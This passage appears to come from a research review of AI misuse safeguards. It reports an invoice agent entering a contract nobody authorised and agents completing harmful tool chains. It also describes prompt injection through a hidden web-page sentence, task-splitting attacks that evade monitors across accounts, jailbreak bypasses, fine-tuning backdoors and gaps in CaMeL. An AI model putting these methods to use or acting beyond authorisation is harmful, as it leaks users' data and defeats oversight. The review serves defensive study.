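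The model learned this ranking through training, so further training can disturb it. Two of the attacks that Egler and colleagues studied trained the model on harmless examples paired with a particular system prompt. When the deployer later combined that system prompt with harmful requests, the model complied. Many of the altered models in the study looked fairly safe in a standard test and became harmful only with the right system prompt, code or trigger. A provider that tests a customer's model with default settings can therefore miss harmful behavior that appears under the customer's settings.

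An external filter doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The provider can let every deployer adjust it, loosen it only for approved customers, or keep it the same for everyone. A hospital might reasonably want a looser filter on descriptions of injuries, but no ordinary customer needs a looser one on nerve agents.

It is becoming common for developers to require approval before customers can use a model's hacking abilities. OpenAI plans to retire a specialised cybersecurity model and advises its users to switch to "the most capable cyber model available to you", which implies that different customers have access to different models. Anthropic runs separate programmes for security professionals and life scientists, each of which loosens the safeguards in that field.

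A model's safety behaviour can also depend on the service through which a deployer buys access. Murphy and colleagues warn that Google's Gemini API and Vertex AI differ substantially in safety behaviour, although both give access to Gemini models. Test results from one service may therefore be a poor guide to the other.

### One model with and without safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both had the same weights, so the difference was in software on the server.

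Fable 5's external filters are AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a filter detects one, a weaker model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. claudekit's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a third-party summary, says that developers who build on the model directly receive a refusal in their software and can choose to have another Claude model retry the request. This setting is safe to leave to the deployer because neither choice gives access to the Fable 5 abilities that Anthropic considers dangerous.

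#### Outside testing

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. They spent more than 1,000 hours and found none. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful hacking requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief early test. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before they are widely used.

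Researchers at Amazon soon found a narrower bypass. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of this, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), much weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same code. Anthropic says the bypass worked only on requests in a "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which Anthropic blocks as a precaution. The company trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The US government's AI testing body examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong.

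The 99% applies to a technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence about the next technique. The speed of the repair is more impressive, since the new filter applied to every customer, whether they wanted it or not, less than three weeks after the suspension.

#### False alarms

At launch, Anthropic said that the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate varied widely by subject because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology. In a small test reported on the website seconds0, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The site names no author, and the overall rate of 36% depends on how many of the questions were about biology, but the result fits Anthropic's description.

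In August, Anthropic retrained the biology filter with more detailed rules about harmless uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that switches to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, fell by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biologists.

The next version, Fable 5.1, relaxed the hacking filters too. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session. This was partly because the model could now look for software flaws, though it could not write code to exploit them. Its filters were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

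Anthropic's figures also give a rough idea of how much the remaining safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two are the same model, so the gap probably comes mostly from tasks that the filters passed to a weaker model.

#### Restrictions the deployer cannot see

Anthropic also gave Fable 5 a restriction and didn't notify users when it took effect. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's 319-page technical report on the model, which says that Anthropic had limited the model's effectiveness on requests about building advanced language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic reversed this policy a day after the launch, when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

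A hidden restriction is harder to get around because the deployer doesn't know when it has taken effect. But an honest deployer can't tell its effects from the model's ordinary mistakes, and outsiders can't easily test whether the restriction works.

#### Who keeps the records

Anthropic at first required records of all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including through other companies' clouds, to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Business customers objected on privacy grounds, and with Fable 5.1 Anthropic announced a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no stored records.

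Anthropic says it can still detect and respond to misuse under the new system, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This should work well when an employee misuses the model without the customer's knowledge, but much less well when the customer itself is trying to get around the restriction.

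## Experiments on splitting tasks and combining permitted answers

Anthropic wanted to keep those records partly because a customer can get a forbidden result without sending a forbidden request. Researchers call this decomposition. In one form, the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues described, the customer asks for permitted parts and combines the answers. Decomposition requires no access to the model's weights or settings, so an end user can do it as easily as a deployer. Attackers have already used it in real campaigns.

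A check that examines each request separately can't detect someone splitting a prohibited task into permitted requests, because honest people send the same requests. A stricter check would mostly block those people. Experiments can measure how much an attacker gains by splitting tasks, and whether keeping a record of earlier requests helps the provider prevent this.

### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

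Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt ran the first systematic test of splitting tasks between models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). Their attacker has a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that usually complies but often isn't capable enough. Many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one, so the attacker can give the hard part to the strong model and the easy part to the weak one.

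In the main experiment, the attacker wanted working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote a sound program from a request that didn't mention the flaw, and the weak model then added it. Jones and colleagues tried this on 300 combinations of program and flaw.

| Weak model | Success alone | Alone, in two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
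| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 17% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 16% | 31% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it refused. When the weak models carried out both steps of the split task, they gained almost nothing or did worse, so splitting the task wasn't enough by itself. The benefit depended heavily on which weak model was used. Llama 2 13B apparently couldn't make even the easy change reliably, and Mixtral gained only six points, which could be chance.

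For tasks with no obvious harmless part, the weak model invented similar but harmless problems, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples. On 130 hacking tasks, this raised Mixtral's success rate from 11% to 22%.

GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked, and another model had written the tasks, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Still, the judge's errors can't explain a jump from 3% to 43%. A more serious objection is that the attacker may not have needed two models. Jones and colleagues didn't try hard to jailbreak the strong models, and they acknowledge that better jailbreaks might have worked more often on some tasks.

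### Questions that only a refusing model can answer

An attacker gains nothing by splitting a task that a weak model can already do or that a strong model doesn't refuse. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025) that newer models such as GPT-4o answered the earlier study's example tasks when asked directly. They therefore built a benchmark of questions that weak models got wrong, well-guarded models refused, and strong models with less strict safety training could answer. Only about 1% of the machine-written candidate questions met all three conditions, which left 50 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and another set on cybersecurity.

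The weak model, a small Qwen model, split each question into parts, sent the parts to the strong model and worked out an answer from the replies. The measure is uplift, the attacker's success rate with the strong model's help minus the weak model's rate alone, which was about the same as guessing.

Splitting helped most against the models that refused the most questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly and 19% with the best of four jailbreaks. With splitting, using a weak model trained to split questions well, it reached 51%, even though it answered only about half of the parts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65% correctly when asked directly, and jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting (89% against 82%).

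The gain from splitting the forbidden questions must have come from avoiding refusals, rather than from the strong model doing more work on each question. When Brown and colleagues split questions that the strong model answers without refusing, its accuracy fell.

The gain was smaller for cybersecurity, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions in the first place. There were only 50 biology questions, so each one is worth two percentage points. The answer key came from agreement among three strong models, not from experts, so the attacker may sometimes have scored points for repeating a mistake those models shared.

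#### Better models give more useful pieces

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, tested whether larger models are more useful to an attacker who splits up a harmful task. They split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions and put each question to the model in a separate conversation. The same program split the goals and combined the answers every time, so only the model answering the questions changed. Four AI judges compared the combined answers two at a time. In both the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models tended to give answers that were more useful to the attacker once combined.

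Only complete refusals made the combined answers less harmful. DeepSeek's model refused 11% of the neutral questions outright, and its combined answers were comparatively harmless. GPT-5.2 refused under 2% outright and partly answered another 19%. Its combined answers were among the more harmful, because a partial answer can contain the information the attacker needs.

Liao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's risk can differ from the risk already present in its training data. If the attacker asks k questions and the model's answers have an average excess loss of Δ (how much worse the model predicts the answers than a perfect copy of the data would), the model's probability of producing a forbidden result differs from the data's by at most √(kΔ/2). For five questions, this limit is below 1 only if Δ is below 0.4 for a whole answer. Long answers from real models probably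 exceed that, which makes the limit uninformative, since probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The experiment is therefore much better evidence than the theorem that size matters.

### Training a model on harmless answers

In the attacks described so far, the attacker needs the strong model for every new task. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested a method that uses the strong model only to collect training data. They collected a safeguarded model's answers to harmless questions in a field close to a hazardous one. They then took a copy of an open-weight model that no longer refused requests, fine-tuned it on those answers, and tested it on eight tasks about chemical weapons.

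They report the result as the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (trained − weak) / (strong − weak).

Here "weak" is the open-weight model's score before training, "trained" is its score after training, and "strong" is the strong model's score without its safeguards. If the three scores were 1, 3 and 6, training would have recovered (3 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 40% of the gap.

The actual figure for Llama 3.3 70B was 38.8%, measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strong model's answers must have contributed something hard to get elsewhere, because training on textbooks or on the open-weight model's own answers gave little or no improvement. Similar answers about more distant sciences helped much less, so the open-weight model had not merely copied a more confident style.

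#### How much the safeguard helped

Harmful data still worked better. In a separate comparison, training on harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap and training on harmless ones recovered 33.7%, so a safeguard that blocks the harmful answers removes about a third of the gain. That benefit may not last. When Kaunismaa and colleagues trained the same Llama model on harmless answers from the newer Claude Opus 4, it recovered 71.1% of the original gap, more than it had with the older model's harmful answers.

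A stricter filter slowed the attack but did not make it less effective. Kaunismaa and colleagues tried a filter that had held up well against jailbreaks. It blocked 99.92% of their original harmless questions, so an honest chemistry student would have found the model nearly useless. The researchers then wrote other harmless questions that the filter let through. Training on the answers to those questions recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for answers from a similar model without the filter.

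#### Grading the answers

These results depend on a new grading method. The older one counts technical keywords, so an answer can score well despite a mistake that would ruin the procedure. When Kaunismaa and colleagues planted mistakes in good answers, the keyword count caught 10.5% of them. The new method, in which an AI judge compares each main step with reference answers, caught 50.9%. (The match with the 50.9% for harmful data is a coincidence.) Human experts agreed with the new method about which answer was better 88% of the time, and with the old one 75% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the experts 72% of the time.

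The older method also made the attack look stronger, with 61.5% of the gap in scores recovered instead of 38.8%. The newer method still missed about half of the planted mistakes, and nobody tried the instructions in a laboratory. The share of the gap recovered doesn't measure how close someone is to a weapon.

### Defences that remember earlier requests

If each request is harmless alone, the provider has to look at several together. Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark includes a simple defence that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a model judge them as a group. This works better than keeping the most recent requests, because an attacker could then push the suspicious ones out of memory by asking many innocent questions.

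The defence's score is the chance that it ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random honest case. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect monitor would score 1. With a large Llama model as the judge, the memory raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86, but attackers who mixed in many harmless requests could still cause a lot of false alarms. The defence also assumes that each user keeps the same account.

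Researchers have since begun to test agents, which can carry out the parts of a split task as well as describe them. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built a benchmark of harmful agent tasks in which every step is executable and harmless on its own. A monitor for agents has to judge quickly as well as correctly, because nobody can recall stolen data after an agent has sent it.

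*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups and gave a monitor credit only if its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. The monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at telling whether a conversation contained a split-up attack, scoring 0.95 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. But all 17 were poor at locating the harm within the conversation. A provider that looked only at the 0.95 would overestimate how many attacks it could stop in time. An AI model wrote the agents' replies and simulated their tools, so real conversations might be easier or harder to monitor.

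#### Linking requests across accounts

Attackers can also spread the parts over several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack for difficult hacking exercises. A weaker model held the overall goal and gave narrow tasks to GPT-5.2 agents that didn't have the full context. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone but 37% to 40% of them this way. An ordinary monitor caught essentially every attack split within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

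The defence groups similar requests from all users, as Clio does with conversations, but it does so continuously. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious requests, another model reviews them together. Most requests never reach this review, so about 99% of traffic is barely delayed.

With ten honest conversations for every attacking one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of honest conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% with a similar refusal rate. (The 20% above comes from a separate test, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.) With a hundred honest conversations for every attacking one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, and both refused something in about 1.5% of honest conversations. The improvement is worthwhile, but on a service with a million honest conversations a day, a 1.5% rate would mean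 refusals in 15,000 of them. Attacks are probably far rarer than one in a hundred on a real service, and Brown and colleagues found that the new monitor's advantage narrows as honest traffic becomes very large.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a better balance in *TwinGate* without using account information. Their system learns to match requests that look different but serve the same hidden purpose. They say it caught more than 76% of the harmful goals in their test data, with false alarms on fewer than 0.2% of requests. Liao and colleagues trained a small search model for the same job, and it found related requests better than much larger general-purpose models.

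### When the provider cannot link identities

In August 2026, Sun, Zhao and colleagues, a team that included TwinGate's lead author, published much more pessimistic results in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They considered an attacker who can send each request under a new identity and combine the answers elsewhere. Even if the provider remembers everything, it can't see who ends up with which answers.

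Suppose an attacker needs three pieces of code, and 10, 20 and 50 honest users also want them. If the provider can't tell the attacker from the others, it can stop the attack only by refusing one piece to everybody, and the cheapest choice is the first, at a cost of 10 honest users. If the provider is willing to refuse only five honest users on average, it can toss a coin and block that piece half the time, so the attacker succeeds half the time. In general, for an attacker with one try at each piece, the lowest achievable success rate is

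max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the expected number of honest requests that the provider blocks and D is the number it must block to be certain of stopping the attack. A better understanding of the requests doesn't improve this, because the attacker and the honest users really do want the same thing.

If the provider knows which requests come from the same attacker, it can allow all the pieces of a split task except the last. Sun and colleagues calculated that a monitor with this knowledge would stop every attack without blocking any honest requests.

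#### The cost in false blocks

The experiment used 91 forbidden programming tasks, run only in an isolated environment. Models refused each task as a whole but supplied its parts. The researchers also created 11,393 honest requests for the same parts, called matched requests. Earlier tests had mostly compared attacks with unrelated traffic, which is much easier to distinguish from an attack. A defence could block at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones.

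None of the ten policies tested met both limits and reliably stopped attacks. When the kinds of task were new to the defences and many honest users wanted the same parts, the attacker succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt per part and every time with two. TwinGate and a version of Brown and colleagues' grouping monitor blocked almost none of the attack when they kept within the limits. Settings of TwinGate that met only the limit for matched requests blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests.

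The researchers gave one policy an unfair advantage by specifying exactly which part each request supplied. The policy stopped every attack when it treated all users as one, but it also blocked 22% to 25% of the matched requests. With a separate record for each identity, it blocked no honest requests and no attacks.

A provider might still find 22% acceptable, because it applies only to requests for those particular parts. If these made up 1% of honest requests, the policy would block about 0.2% of all honest requests. Almost all of the blocked requests would come from one group, though, such as programmers who work on security.

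#### Retries and recognisable users

The provider has an advantage if honest users return under accounts it recognises while the attacker always appears as a newcomer. In that case, blocking newcomers from one necessary part of the task stopped every single-attempt attack while refusing only about 0.8% of matched requests. But the attacker succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Attackers can also learn from each refusal which wording or type of account gets through. In simulations, a standard learning method raised their success from 47% to 99%, while the provider never found out whether it had blocked an attacker or an honest customer.

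These results depend on how often honest users want the same pieces as attackers. Nobody knows how often real users do, and Sun and colleagues constructed the honest requests themselves. When they included only one matched honest request for each attack request, the best policy within the limits held the attacker's success rate to 40% on the first attempt, though it rose to 84% after five. They also assume that attackers can easily get new identities. A provider can make this harder by verifying customers, requiring payment or limiting new accounts, and it can reserve the most dangerous capabilities for customers it has checked.

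Such measures should work better on deployers than on anonymous end users, because a company with a contract and a billing address is easier to recognise. It is harder to tell whether requests that arrive through a deployer's product come from one person, since the deployer controls the accounts. Even a complete record of a deployer's requests to one provider leaves out its requests to other providers and anything it ran on its own computers.

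## Experiments on agents that connect several tools

The software a deployer runs on its own computers matters more when the model is an agent, because an agent acts on the answers it gets. The model itself only produces text. Software called a harness gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model calls, and returns the result so that the model can select its next step. A tool connection links the harness to an outside system, such as a calendar, a database or a web browser.

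OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, describes two common arrangements. Either the company runs the harness and the provider runs only the model, or the provider runs both. In both cases the company decides which data and applications the agent can reach. A provider can test each tool it supplies, but it doesn't know which other tools a customer will connect.

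OpenAI therefore advises customers to test tools in combination. In one example from its guide, which involves no attacker, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The seller and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract.

### Three acceptable tools that leak together

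Suppose an accountancy firm gives its assistant tools to read client files, open web pages and send messages. An employee asks the assistant to look up a supplier's opening hours and send them to a colleague. Someone has hidden a sentence on the supplier's page telling AI assistants to find the latest tax return and send it to an outside address. The model receives the employee's request and the web page as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. If it follows the hidden sentence, it sends a client's tax return to a stranger, even though it was permitted both to read the file and to send messages.

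Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, wrote that it is dangerous when an agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The firm can prevent the leak by removing any one of these, but it may not notice which tools supply them. Even without the messaging tool, the firm could leak data through a tool that opens web pages, because the agent can write a client's details into the web address it requests.

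### Harm from a sequence of permitted calls

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested sequences of tool calls in which every call but the last looks harmless. In one example, a user asks an agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to clear out old compressed files, which destroys the only remaining copy. The researchers built nearly 500 cases and tried them on eight models. The attacker had up to three attempts at the final step and succeeded about nine times in ten.

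The sequence of steps accounts for only part of the attacks' success. When the researchers removed the earlier steps and asked for the harmful result in a single request, the agent still complied in nearly three-quarters of the cases they compared. They had also written the earlier steps into the conversation history, so the models could not refuse them. The attacker knew everything about the simulated environment. In a small test on real tool servers, where the attacker had to find out what was there, the success rate was about a third. The models are now old, and one of them, GPT-4.1, both planned the attacks and judged the results.

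Li and colleagues told the agent to weigh harms against benefits before each call. This cut attackers' success rate on the first attempt from almost nine in ten to about six in ten, but by the third attempt the rate had nearly returned to its original level. Attackers did worse when they knew the exact wording of the defence, because they argued with it instead of letting the conversation lead naturally to the last step, which made the agent more cautious.

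Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested newer models with "skills", reusable modules that deployers can install in an agent. In one test, a read-only skill could find a target, such as a device, and another skill could act on it. As expected, harm almost never occurred when the agent had only one of the skills, since neither could do the whole job. With both skills and an ordinarily worded task, harm occurred in about a third of trials overall, but the rate varied widely by model. DeepSeek-V4 completed the harmful chain in more than nine in ten trials, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did.

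Opus 4.5 did much worse in another test. It never installed a harmful skill in about 400 trials without an endorsement, but it installed one every time after a review skill had endorsed it. With the endorsement, Opus 4.6 installed one only about a quarter of the time. A provider therefore can't assume that a model that resists one dangerous combination will resist others. Xie and colleagues ran all these tests in mock environments, so the rates in real companies could be quite different.

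### Limiting what an agent may combine

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, the rule limits an unsupervised agent to two of three abilities per session: processing untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally.

The accountancy firm could follow the rule by letting the assistant message only colleagues and open only web addresses from a trusted source. It could also keep client files away from any assistant that browses the web. Either choice blocks the leak however someone words the hidden sentence, provided the firm has classified its tools correctly. Meta reports no experiment on how often developers classify tools correctly, and it concedes that some useful agents don't fit the rule.

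The rule also covers only one session of one agent. If one assistant reads the web and client files and passes its notes to another that sends messages, each may follow the rule even though together they have all three abilities. McCullough's result on joined components describes the same kind of failure. The rule also isn't meant to guard against an agent's own user, so it wouldn't stop a user who talks the agent into deleting the only copy of a document.

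### Approval by a person

If an agent needs all three abilities, Meta recommends supervising it, for example by having a person approve its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of requests for permission. Most requests were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people were careless.

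Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. People may well be more careful with their employer's code, but they seem unlikely to stay alert through hundreds of requests a day. The automated check has limits too. The safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it.

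### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, keeps malicious text away from the model that decides what to do. It doesn't try to recognise such text. Willison (2025) explains the system in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder.

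A planning model receives only the request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. The software that runs the program labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks those labels against a policy before each tool call. Since Bob's address came from an email, the software treats it as untrusted. If the address matches a known contact, the software sends the reminder. Otherwise, it can ask the user.

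The main guarantee is that an instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives the email. The email can still supply a false address, which the policy has to catch, and it can influence which of the program's existing branches runs.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. These agents need plans with dozens of branches, which an attacker can exploit. For example, a fake cookie notice in an advert could send the agent to a malicious site through a branch meant for real cookie notices. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

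#### How many tasks still get done

The usual test for these defences is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's published results. With OpenAI's o4-mini, one attack in 963 succeeded, and the agent completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the type of task. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks.

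Other papers have found a greater loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

CaMeL seems to lower task completion less as models get better at planning. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that on another set of professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They left the policy checks off, so a deployer who needs those should expect a larger drop.

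#### Gaps in the tracking

Garby and colleagues also found ways to leak secrets despite CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program starts with a public note that says "high" and changes it to "low" if a customer's secret balance is low. CaMeL marks the note as secret only if the program changes it. When the balance is high, the note stays public, so the program can send it to anyone and reveal that the balance is high. The researchers designed a programming language for agents that prevents such leaks and gave a computer-checked proof of its protection. On the banking tasks, an agent written in this language did about as well as CaMeL without policy checks.

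The guarantee can also fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL: a coordinator, one that read a database of job applicants, and one that sent messages. They planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator treated the database text as untrusted but included a summary of it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the whole request as if it came from a user, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

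Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this weakness exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if some tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass results to one another freely. Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the data never reaches the receiving agent's planning model.

In the tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels. Attacks therefore did exploit the flaw, but rarely. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, but the attacks came from a fixed collection, and an attacker who adapted to the model might do better.

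#### Rules for whole sequences

CaMeL checks each call as it happens, which makes it awkward to enforce a rule about a whole sequence. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before any tool runs. Its software maps every path the plan could take and looks for one that breaks a rule, for example by disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If it finds one, it has the planning model repair the plan. The check sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops.

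A rule of this kind could forbid deleting the last copy of a document, but the user in Li and colleagues' example spreads the steps over several requests. If each request produces its own plan, the check would also need a record of what earlier plans did.

### A deployer who wants the dangerous combination

Prompt injection and deliberate misuse by a deployer can involve the same tools but call for different defences. A deployer wants protections against an outsider's prompt injection to work. But a deployer who deliberately builds a dangerous combination of tools may control those tools, the harness and the policies.

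CaMeL trusts the user's request by design, and Nikolaou and colleagues make the same assumption. If the owner of the accountancy firm tells the agent to send every client's file to a data broker, CaMeL prevents web pages from interfering with that request. A policy could forbid the transfer, but the owner can rewrite the policy. None of these CaMeL experiments gave the attacker control of the harness, so their low attack rates don't measure the threat from a deployer who has that control. Li and colleagues test a closer case, in which the attacker is the agent's own user, but that attacker still can't change the agent's tools or standing instructions.

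| Defence | Can the deployer switch it off? |
|---|---|
| Limit on combining abilities | Yes, by connecting another tool or agent |
| Approval by a person | Yes, by approving everything or turning the requests off |
| Data-flow tracking | Yes, if the deployer runs the harness or writes the policies |
| Refusals and monitoring of a hosted model | Not directly, unless the provider offers a setting for it |
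| Limits enforced by the connected service | Only if the deployer controls that service |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users can turn off all permission requests, which it calls unsafe in most situations. Company administrators can disable auto mode entirely. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Most of these users presumably want fewer interruptions, but a hostile deployer could use the same options.

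A provider that runs the harness could refuse to connect certain tools to the same agent, but the deployer could then use a different harness or copy one agent's output into another by hand. Even when the deployer runs the harness, a hosted model usually has to receive the instructions and tool results, so the model's provider can check them for harmful sequences. As with split tasks, though, the provider can't see what the deployer does elsewhere.

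OpenAI recommends enforcing limits as close as possible to the action they restrict. A bank that caps payments can enforce the cap regardless of who built the agent or which model it uses. But if the deployer owns both the customer database and the mail server, no outside service can limit what the agent moves from one to the other.

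## Surveys of modified models in circulation

Researchers can easily remove refusals from open-weight models, but a provider also needs to know how many people outside research do so. Many of these people publish their modified models on Hugging Face, where anyone can search for them. Researchers have used these public listings to count modified models, trace who copies them and see what others build with them.

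### Two counts

10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted the modified models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that typically describe such models, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific accounts. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and discarded about 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original models, whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals, and 8,164 repackaged copies. Repackaging usually means storing each weight less precisely, so the model needs less memory and can run on an ordinary computer.

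Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs didn't estimate its error rate. The count also misses models on other platforms and any that people keep private.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, had already found 8,608 modified models by September 2025. That total includes repackaged copies. It probably also includes some models made for interactive fiction rather than to remove refusals, because one of the search terms was "roleplay". The two surveys searched for and sorted models so differently that their totals can't show how fast the number grew.

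Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the 8,608 models, favouring large and recent ones from different families, so the results don't describe the whole set. The 20 models complied with 80.0% of 50 unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. (An earlier version of the paper gave the first figure as 74.1%, which 10a Labs cites.) GPT-5 graded the answers, and its verdict on whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in 299 of 300 sampled cases. The grading is therefore fairly reliable, although it counted partial compliance as compliance and didn't test whether the advice would work.

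Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% of the modified models before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, which would fit Dahlgren and Muhamed's experiment, in which a Phi model resisted tampering best. Phi may instead have become less popular.

### What automation changed

Growth in new modified models seemed to be slowing by August 2025, which Sokhansanj attributed to a shortage of notable new models to modify. Growth picked up again after a free tool released in November 2025 automated refusal removal, which had previously required some knowledge of how models work internally. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original modified models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts that had published at least one rose from about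 640 to over 1,055.

The tool explains only part of the increase. It accounted for about 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves roughly 155 a month from other methods, still well above 89. Some of those 155 may also have been made with the tool, since a fifth of the originals in the survey had no information about how they were modified. People also had more models to modify. Chinese models, mostly Alibaba's Qwen family, rose from 1% of new modified models in early 2024 to about half from the spring of 2025.

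The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. With the new tool, removing them takes much less skill.

### Why copies outlast the original

Several people are usually involved in distributing a modified model. One person removes the refusals and publishes the result. Someone else downloads it, compresses it and posts the smaller version under another account, often in several formats for different kinds of computer. Other people may then add it to a separate registry from which applications can install it. Each copy works without the original, so deleting the original leaves the copies available.

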